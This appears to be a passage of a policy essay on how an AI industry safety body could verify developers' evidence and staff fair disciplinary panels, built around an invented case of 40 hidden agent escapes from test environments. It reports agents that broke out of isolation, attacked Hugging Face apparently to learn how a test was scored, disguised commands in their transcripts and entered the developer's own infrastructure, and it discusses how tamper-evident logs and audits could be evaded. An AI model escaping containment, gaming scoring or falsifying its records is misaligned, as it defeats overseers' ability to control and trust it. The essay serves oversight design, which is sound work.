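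A developer should get most of the credit if it reports before the body or the victim knows, and much less if it reports afterwards. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. The credit should also depend on handing over the full logs, because a developer can use a short confession to steer investigators away from something worse. In the invented case, a developer that found the 40 runs itself and reported them within days would deserve a large reduction. If it confessed only after the employee had complained, it would deserve a small one, and only if it also handed over the other 19,960 logs.

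## Checking the accused company's evidence independently

Suppose the developer in the invented case relents and hands over all 20,000 run logs, saying that none shows an agent reaching an outside system. The panel would still not know whether someone had edited the logs, whether any were missing, or whether they show what the developer says. It needs an independent verifier to settle these questions, meaning an outside person or body that checks a respondent's evidence against the underlying systems and records. Each question needs its own method, because confirming that the logs are authentic would not show whether the 40 disputed runs are missing, and a complete set could still contain forged entries.

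### Are the records authentic?

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change it without leaving a trace. The standard way to build one is to have the logging program store in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If an engineer later edits entry 300, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 301. The engineer could hide the edit by recomputing every later hash, so the developer should also send the newest hash to an outsider, perhaps once an hour. A rewritten log would then conflict with the outsider's copy of the hash, which the developer cannot change.

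Such a chain protects records from the weeks before a complaint, which a list of hashes made on the day of the complaint cannot do. But it can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. With AI agents, that is a practical worry even if every employee is honest. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July attack on Hugging Face and found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed, agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but a hash chain would have preserved the false entries unchanged.

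A verifier can compare the times and addresses in an agent's transcript with traffic records kept by the cloud provider and by the server the agent contacted. Disguising a command in the transcript does not change those records. The developer can get part of the same benefit by recording network traffic on a separate machine that the agents cannot reach.

### Are the records complete?

The developer says that the logs contain no incidents. Reading all 20,000 might take months, so the verifier reads a random sample. Let *N* be the number of logs, *m* the number of hidden incidents among them and *n* the size of the sample. Each incident has a chance of *n*/*N* of landing in the sample, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is about

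1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*

The formula is approximate because it treats the incidents as independent, which makes very little difference here. If the employee is right about the 40 runs, 500 random logs have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The verifier needs about 1,440 logs for a 95 per cent chance.

| Hidden incidents among 20,000 logs | Chance that 500 random logs include one | Random logs needed for a 95% chance |
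|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 19,000 |
| 5 | 12% | about 9,000 |
| 40 | 64% | about 1,440 |
| 400 | over 99.9% | about 150 |

None of this applies to the 500 logs that the developer offered to select.

A clean random sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the 40 incidents are real, a random sample of 500 logs will miss them all 36 per cent of the time. A panel that first thought the employee and the developer equally likely to be right should still give the employee about a 27 per cent chance after a clean sample of 500, but only about 5 per cent after a clean sample of 1,440. Sampling exposes widespread problems much more reliably than rare ones, and even a single escape can be serious.

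The calculation holds only if the reader recognises every incident on seeing it. A reader who overlooks one in five has only a 55 per cent chance of finding an incident in 500 logs. Readers are likely to overlook some, since many transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A better plan is to have a program search all 20,000 logs for connections to outside addresses, and have people read a random sample of the logs in which it finds none.

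Sampling the logs a developer provides can't reveal a run the developer left out. To find one, the verifier has to start from a different list and trace its items back to the logs. Wijk and colleagues did this with messages that agents had posted to each other on an improvised message board. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts OpenAI had given them for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The check was clever, but OpenAI had supplied the messages as well as the transcripts.

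In the invented case, the verifier could start from a cloud provider's record of outgoing connections and look for a log of the run behind each one. If 100 randomly chosen connections all lead to a log, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all connections in the record lack one. The suspicious connections may also be few enough to trace every one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also suggests compute accounting, which means tracking what a company used its processors for and looking for unexplained use. This could expose a large secret training run, but it would probably miss 40 deleted test runs, which would be about 0.2 per cent of the computing time if all the runs were equally long. Numbering each run before it starts is a far cheaper way to detect deletions on that scale.

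### Do the records show what the company says?

The two sides may agree that a log is genuine and still disagree about what happened. The developer might say that the test environment blocked all 40 attempts, or that the problem came from a faulty setting it has since corrected. The verifier can check such claims by running the tests again. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reproduce a sample of a company's internal tests to confirm that the company ran them as it described. They also want auditors to work where the company can't watch or influence the tests.

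The verifier needs the model version, instructions, tools and network settings used in the original test. Testing the version on sale may not help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before a final version existed, so testing the final version could not have caught them. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test.

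Even an identical model does not act the same way every time. If an agent escapes in one run out of 500, as the employee alleges, 100 repeat runs have only an 18 per cent chance of producing an escape, and the verifier would need about 1,500 for a 95 per cent chance. A failure to reproduce the behaviour is therefore weak evidence in the developer's favour. A single escape during testing would disprove a claim that the environment made escape impossible, but the panel would still need the original logs to find that an agent escaped on the dates in the complaint.

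### What outsiders could check after the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a useful test of these methods. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research. Their joint report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day.

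OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on its premises at the end of July. They returned twice in August, for six days altogether. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data. METR took no payment, but for the analysis it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit the investigators valued at roughly $400,000.

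On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its findings would have rested on the company's narrower selection.

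They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. Several things remained out of reach:

- The investigators could not run the main model again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. Agents got into OpenAI's own infrastructure in the following days and might have altered records there, but the investigators had no transcripts from that time.
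- They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.
- There was too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

Locking the model away was a sensible safety measure, but it removed the best way to test any claim about why the model acted as it did. A safety body could require the developer to keep such a model in a sealed environment where a verifier can run it under supervision.

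OpenAI also had a good deal of influence over the text. It could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited quotations from the models' raw reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they write that some of their judgment calls in drafting were affected by the possibility that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though they stand by their conclusions.

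I see no reason to doubt them, but a panel should not accept evidence prepared on these terms.

The respondent should be able to correct factual errors in writing, and the panel should see both the verifier's draft and the corrections. The verifier's scope would also have to differ from that of the outside reviewers, whose remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. As a result, their report explains what the agents did in far more detail than what managers knew or should have done. A panel would have to decide both.

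### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far an audit of an AI company should be trusted. At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's word, and at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors get | What they can still miss |
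|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Use of several model versions, company documents, some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion |
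| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The authors recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if the plan succeeded. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but less so about the limits they admit to.

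An AAL-2 audit can catch a company that shows only its favourable test results, which would help in the invented case. But it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors, and in a contested case someone may have accused it of doing that. The six days at OpenAI were shorter than even an AAL-1 audit, although the raw transcripts went beyond what that level normally includes.

A panel does not have to wait for AAL-3, because its job is much narrower than auditing a whole company. It could apply the most demanding methods to just one set of test runs. But it would then risk what the paper calls an abstraction error, where auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. If the 40 escapes happened in a research project that the developer doesn't count as testing, even a flawless check of the 20,000 logs would miss them. The verifier therefore needs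 the power to widen the search when it finds signs of activity elsewhere. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards provide, with a fair process for settling disagreements.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

A verifier that arrives after a complaint spends its first days learning how the company's systems work. An embedded assessor, who works inside the developer with continuing access to some of its systems and staff, could start at once. Anthropic was the first to pledge such a programme, with assessors given the same access as an employee. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September.

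OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

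The terms of Transluce's assessment of OpenAI are unusually well documented because the assessors insisted on publishing them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week assessment on site, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff members, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

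Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would work for four months, with a similar right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

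Many researchers were disappointed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, said OpenAI was quietly walking back Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR had asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the article's main complaints.

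OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and obtain official statements about things they had learned informally. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

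That is a fair defence of a voluntary first attempt, and OpenAI has disclosed more about its terms than most companies would, but the terms would be a poor basis for a hearing. Apollo's terms let an employee who is not on the approved list approach the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. The employee in the invented case could hardly report 40 hidden escapes that way without the company finding out. The disputed tests probably involved unreleased models, so terms like Transluce's would keep the results from the public.

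As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a panel would need to know. Yet OpenAI counts the programme towards its promises under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The scope may also already be in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), a thinly sourced report from early December, reports that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering only part of one model's training.

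Anthropic's pledge deserves the same scrutiny because Altman's sounded much like it before OpenAI wrote it into contracts. The details to compare are who approves the assessors, whether the assessors can read internal messages, whether staff can speak to them in confidence, and who can change their reports.

A safety body could make embedded assessors far more useful by setting some of their contract terms itself. These terms should let assessors testify and give the panel their notes, whatever the developer may redact from the public version. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but the panel should still receive the finding during the delay.

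### Who picks and pays the verifier

The best evidence on this comes from a study of pollution control in Gujarat, India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

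The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the 233 plants in the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random selection of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

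Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

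The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two competent people may disagree about whether an agent "reached" a system. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to choose from. Still, the experiment shows that professionally qualified auditors with a legal duty to report honestly can produce largely worthless reports when the companies they inspect choose who gets the work.

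The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* applies this worry to AI. Several bills would have the government license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify that developers meet safety standards. Developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO, which gives it a financial reason to be lenient. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer's safety loses its own money.

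Insurance could improve routine checks, but an insurer would make a poor verifier in a contested case. If a finding of violation helped victims sue, the insurer might have to pay them, so it would want the developer to win. If the policy excluded deliberate violations, the insurer might instead want a finding that the developer broke the rules deliberately, so that it wouldn't have to pay.

Removing the fee would solve only part of the problem. METR takes no payment for its assessments. Yet Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. His remark is consistent with the footnote in the Hugging Face report. Access to unreleased models may be worth more than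 money to a research group, so a developer that can withdraw that access has influence even over a verifier it does not pay.

California has moved furthest towards dealing with this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's bill SB 813 in September 2026, although the Institute for Law and AI's essay lists it as having failed. The law sets up a framework for IVOs, according to Random Lengths News, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. On 18 November a four-person expert group convened by Newsom went further, recommending that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or skill, and consider assigning auditors to developers itself. The idea of assigning auditors is still a cautious recommendation, but it does not come only from opponents of a market in auditing. One of the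 four, Gillian Hadfield, had developed the idea of licensed private regulators competing for developers' business.

There is a respectable case for letting developers choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the White House Accord because companies can pick a specialised auditor without waiting for a government to license one. Licensing can be slow, and an official who doesn't understand the technology may approve the wrong people. A developer also has good reason to care who sees its models, since a careless auditor could leak them. Cato also complains that the Accord leaves the government wide latitude to punish companies, which suggests a further worry that officials could send a hostile auditor to a company they dislike.

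These arguments are strongest for routine audits, where a developer that wants to find its own faults will choose a good verifier. They are much weaker once a developer has been accused, because the complainant and the public then have as much at stake in the choice as the developer does. The body could keep a list of qualified verifiers and draw three names at random when a case begins. The developer and the enforcement staff would each strike out one name, and the remaining verifier would do the work for a fixed fee from a fund that all members pay into. Drawing names at random also makes it hard for officials to pick a hostile verifier.

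Finding enough independent verifiers is difficult. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have agreements with OpenAI, so in a case against OpenAI next year each would be judging a company whose goodwill it needs. A rule that excluded every verifier with recent ties to the respondent might leave nobody competent. The body could relax the rule and, as with the repeat measurements in Gujarat, pay a second team to re-examine a random part of the first team's work. The second team could be smaller and less specialised, because it would need to check only a few dozen logs and the conclusions the first team drew from them.

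## Who sits on the panel and how conflicts of interest are handled

A verifier might tell the panel that 40 runs reached a company server that distributes software packages. The panel would still have to decide whether that server was an "outside system", whether managers should have known, and what the penalty should be. If the panellists work for other AI companies, their employers stand to gain or lose from those decisions.

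### Why rivals may be too harsh or too lenient

Suspending a model sends its customers to other developers. Suppose the model would have earned $1 billion during the suspension, and all of that business moves to other members of the safety body. If the body has twelve members, the other eleven gain an average of about $91 million each. If it had as many members as FINRA, the average gain would be about $330,000. An honest panellist might ignore a $91 million gain to their own firm, but the respondent would have trouble believing that they had.

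A panellist may also worry that the ruling will set a precedent that could be used against their own employer. If the body hears two cases a year and each is equally likely to involve any of the twelve member companies, a given company has a 58 per cent chance of facing at least one case within five years. In the invented case, the worry would be immediate, because agents have escaped from test environments at several leading developers. An engineer from any of them would know that a broad reading of "outside system" could turn the employer's own past runs into violations.

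These two pressures won't reliably cancel out. Panellists will probably be lenient about breaches that their own companies might commit, such as failing to report escapes, and harsh about those that only the respondent could have committed.

Investments between developers create further conflicts of interest. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A Google employee judging Anthropic would therefore work for a company that is both its competitor and its shareholder. Thomas warns that companies linked by ownership could vote as a bloc on the body's board, and the same could happen on a panel.

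Staff also move between AI developers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI, had previously worked at OpenAI, according to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. A panellist with a similar career might be judging former colleagues, still own shares in the respondent, or hope to work there.

### When courts find a tribunal biased

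The US Supreme Court dealt with competitors judging each other in *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973). The Alabama Optometric Association, which admitted only self-employed optometrists, accused optometrists employed by the Lee Optical company of unprofessional conduct for working for a corporation. All the members of the state board that would hear the charges belonged to the Association. Corporate employees made up half of the state's optometrists, so the board's members could expect more business if they revoked those employees' licences.

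The trial court asked whether an average person in the board members' position would face "a possible temptation" to be biased, not whether the members actually were. It stopped the hearings, and the Supreme Court agreed that the board members' financial interest disqualified them. The Supreme Court sent the case back only because Alabama's highest court had meanwhile ruled that optometrists could lawfully work for a corporation.

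A similar problem would arise if panellists from companies that keep their models' weights secret judged a developer that publishes its own. The panellists' employers would be competing against an entire business model, as the self-employed optometrists were.

A developer might not be able to challenge the panel's fairness until it faces an accusation. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the fairness of the Texas Optometry Board because the optometrist who brought it faced no disciplinary case. An AI body might therefore not learn that its panel is badly designed until the middle of its first important hearing.

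American courts worry much less about a tribunal that investigates a case and then decides it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin board of practising physicians investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, on suspicion of practising under another name, letting an unlicensed doctor operate at his clinic and splitting fees. After a closed investigative hearing, the board scheduled a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal court blocked that hearing, ruling that the board could not fairly judge charges from its own investigation.

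The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that people who judge such cases are honest and required specific evidence that the investigation had prejudiced them. It contrasted Larkin's case with cases where a judge had money at stake or had been the target of a party's personal abuse. The Wisconsin board had already changed its procedure to comply with the lower court's decision. It assigned one member to investigate each new case and kept the others out of the investigation, which any body could easily do.

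*Withrow* may also be less secure than it was. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) raises a substantial question about agencies whose members approve charges and then rule on them. In *Williams*, a district attorney approved the request for a man's death sentence and decades later, as a state judge, helped decide the man's appeal. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have stepped aside.

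English law is stricter about a professional body's own officers. The Institute of Legal Executives (ILEX) accused Darsho Kaur, a student member, of cheating in two examinations. A disciplinary tribunal that included an ILEX director cleared her over one examination and found against her over the other. It excluded her for at least five years, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. She lost her appeal to a tribunal of two lay members and the vice-president of ILEX.

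The Court of Appeal quashed both decisions in 2011. According to Law Gazette, the court asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. The vice-president had no personal stake in whether Kaur had cheated, but her leading role gave her an "inevitable interest" in ILEX's disciplinary policy, which remained a problem even though lay members outnumbered her. The case note *Kaur, Regina (on The Application of) v Institute of Legal Executives* adds that other professional regulators already kept council members off their tribunals, and that ILEX had since changed its arrangements.

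These decisions raise a problem for Thomas's plan, in which the board approves the rules, oversees enforcement and hears appeals. *Withrow* would probably allow that, but an English court would see the board as being in much the same position as ILEX's vice-president. A board that has spent a year defending its incident-reporting rule will not want to find that the rule was too vague to enforce. A separate tribunal with no board members would avoid the problem with few drawbacks.

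### The hospital rule against direct competitors

Hospitals have long asked doctors to judge colleagues who compete with them for patients. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in the Astoria Clinic and set up a rival practice. Most doctors at the town's only hospital belonged to the clinic. In 1981 a clinic surgeon asked the hospital to review Patrick's right to practise there, and a clinic partner chaired the committee that heard the case. Patrick asked the committee members to testify about their bias against him. They refused, and he resigned before they reached a decision.

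Patrick sued the clinic's partners under antitrust law, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled. An appeals court found substantial evidence of bad faith but threw out the verdict because Oregon law encouraged peer review. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court reinstated Patrick's win. It held that state law could protect the doctors from antitrust liability only if a state official had the power to review their decisions and overturn unjustified ones, and no Oregon official had that power.

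Doctors had already warned Congress that nobody would serve on review panels if it could cost them millions. Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986, after Patrick's trial but before the Supreme Court's ruling. The Act protects hospitals and reviewers from most claims for damages if they reasonably believed that they were improving care, made a reasonable effort to get the facts and gave the doctor a fair hearing. A hospital can be confident of meeting the last condition if it uses one of these:

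- an arbitrator whom both sides accept;
- a hearing officer who is not in direct economic competition with the doctor;
- a panel whose members are not in direct economic competition with the doctor.

The rule is useful because a hospital can check in advance who competes with whom, so the panel does not have to prove its good intentions. But the legal protection can be too generous. Courts presume that a review met the Act's standards unless the doctor proves otherwise, which rarely happens. Lawrence Poliner, a Dallas cardiologist, won a $366 million jury verdict in 2004 over a temporary restriction on his work, but in 2008 an appeals court held that the Act protected the defendants.

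If an AI body adopted the direct-competitor rule, it would exclude almost everyone now working for a member. A hospital can ask a surgeon from another city, who knows the operation but does not compete for the same patients. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers around the world, so a panellist from a developer in another city would still work for a competitor. This is a strong reason to look for panellists outside the member companies, and Congress could reasonably make doing so a condition of any legal protection it offers them.

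### Antitrust exposure

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists. Starting in 2006, after dentists complained about cheap teeth whitening in salons and shopping centres, the board sent at least 47 letters telling these competitors and some of their suppliers to stop. It held no hearings first, and many recipients complied. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board could not claim the state's exemption from antitrust law. When people active in a market control the board that regulates it, the exemption applies only if the state actively supervises the board. The supervisor must review the substance of decisions, have the power to veto or modify them, and not be a participant in the market.

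That ruling concerns state boards, and Congress could give a federal AI body a different exemption. But SAFA, as its founders plan it, would have neither a government supervisor nor an exemption. If panellists from Google and Anthropic withdrew a certificate that customers relied on, the developer that lost it could claim that two competitors had agreed to shut it out of the market. The developer might lose, because courts accept many industry standards that have a good safety reason, but defending the case would still take years.

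Fair procedure can help protect a panel against antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers and refused to give the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's power to regulate its members did not excuse this boycott, mainly because the dealers had no chance to respond. An AI developer could make the same argument if a panel punished it without proper notice and a hearing.

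Congress is considering a much narrower exemption than a panel would need. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July to protect AI companies that share information about threats. Warning a competitor about a security hole is very different from voting to suspend its product. Thomas wants Congress to pass a broader exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust liability.

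### Smaller developers and the "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Taha reports that Gomez accepts the need for AI guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. 李 reports similar fears among people in the industry that SAFA could keep developers of open models out of rule-making.

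Companies have misused standards bodies before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential US safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court upheld antitrust liability in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The steel makers had followed the association's voting rules, so an AI body couldn't rely on such rules to prevent similar abuse.

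Supporters answer that only the largest developers would have to join. Thomas would start with companies whose models took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which only a handful of models had passed. The supervising agency would adjust the threshold, because established companies would set it to suit themselves. Members would elect the industry governors on the board, which would make it harder for one company to pass a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, much as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public and 10 industry governors.

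Those are good answers about rule-making, but they help a small developer much less at a hearing. If the founding companies supply the panellists, a newcomer will still be judged by its largest competitors. Cohere would be in a worse position, because Thomas would bind foreign companies to the rules without giving them votes or board seats. He has sensible security reasons for this, at least for Chinese companies, but a company with no say in the rules has an especially strong claim to a panel that its competitors do not control.

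### How peer panels have behaved

Accounting has used both peer reviewers and public inspectors. Until the early 2000s, US accounting firms that audited public companies had to choose another firm to review their work every three years. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose own staff inspect firms.

In *Comparing Self-Regulation and Statutory Regulation* (2012), Divya Anantharaman compared peer reviews with PCAOB inspections, using small audit firms that had gone through both. Her results suggest that the peer reviewers were more lenient, but this is not conclusive, because peers examined a firm's general quality controls while PCAOB inspectors concentrated on risky audits. The peer reviews still had some value, since Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in 2005 that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after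 a bad one.

Small accounting firms are an imperfect comparison for frontier developers because they could choose reviewers that didn't compete for their clients. The five largest firms are a closer comparison because they competed for the same big companies and reviewed each other. In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte.

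Research on securities disputes helps separate industry background from current business ties. Investors' claims against their brokers usually go to arbitrators on a FINRA panel. *Attorneys as Arbitrators* (2010), by Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Adam Pritchard, found that lawyers on these panels who also represented brokerage firms in other cases awarded investors significantly less. It found no significant effect for arbitrators who represented investors. A lawyer who needs brokerages as clients is in a similar position to an engineer whose employer, or next employer, is an AI developer. The study can't show whether the business ties changed the lawyers' decisions or the brokerages had hired lawyers who already thought like them, but a body that picks panellists should avoid both.

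*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examines how arbitrators were chosen in about 9,000 cases. FINRA gives both sides the same randomly generated list, and each side strikes out names and ranks the rest. Arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were still 40 per cent more likely to be selected than those who favoured consumers. Brokerages appear in many cases and learn which arbitrators to strike, while most investors appear only once. An AI body's enforcement staff would also learn from repeated cases, so they would not share the investors' disadvantage, but the employee in the invented case would, if the rules allowed complainants to strike names at all.

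College sport has tried replacing peers with outsiders in some cases. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) normally sends serious rule violations to a committee made up largely of people from member universities and conferences. In 2018, after a bribery scandal in basketball, a commission led by former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice recommended using outsiders in complicated cases. The NCAA opened its Independent Accountability Resolution Process in August 2019, with outside investigators and a pool of 15 independent panellists. Five panellists heard each case, and nobody could appeal their decision.

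The panel decided only six cases under this process, each between about a year and a half and more than three years after referral. The outside investigators often repeated the NCAA staff's work, and universities complained about the delay and the legal bills. The NCAA decided in 2022 to close the process, and the panel issued its last decision, on the University of Kansas, in October 2023.

The independent panels were not especially tough either. None of them banned a team from postseason tournaments, while the ordinary peer committee banned Oklahoma State in 2020 in a case from the same bribery investigation. The facts differed, so this does not prove that peers were harsher, but it is a reason not to assume that outsiders will always be stricter. It seems an AI safety body could avoid the delay by keeping one investigation, replacing only the judges, and appointing them before the first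 case arrives. According to 李, Rice is among the people SAFA's founders have discussed for its leadership, so they may get advice on this from someone who was there.

### Comparing panel designs

When a firm contests a FINRA disciplinary complaint, FINRA's chief hearing officer appoints a lawyer from an office separate from the enforcement staff to run the hearing. The chief hearing officer then adds two panellists who work or used to work in the securities industry, considering their expertise, conflicts of interest and availability, and favouring people who have rarely served. The three decide by majority vote.

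In the invented case, that would mean a lawyer and two engineers from member companies make the decision. If both engineers wanted a narrow reading of "outside system", they could outvote the lawyer. FINRA can lower this risk by choosing panelists from thousands of firms, but an AI body cannot.

Drawing panellists at random stops anyone from choosing a friendly panel, but the panel will still reflect any bias in the pool. The table shows how often panellists who favour the developer would have enough votes to decide the case by themselves, assuming that the body draws industry panellists at random from a large pool and that the outsiders are neutral.

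| Share of the industry pool leaning towards the developer | Three industry panellists | Two industry panellists and one outsider | One industry panellist and two outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 70% | 78% | 49% | 0% |

In the last column, the industry panellist's vote affects the outcome only when the two outsiders disagree. A non-industry majority therefore helps more than a random draw, provided the outsiders are neutral.

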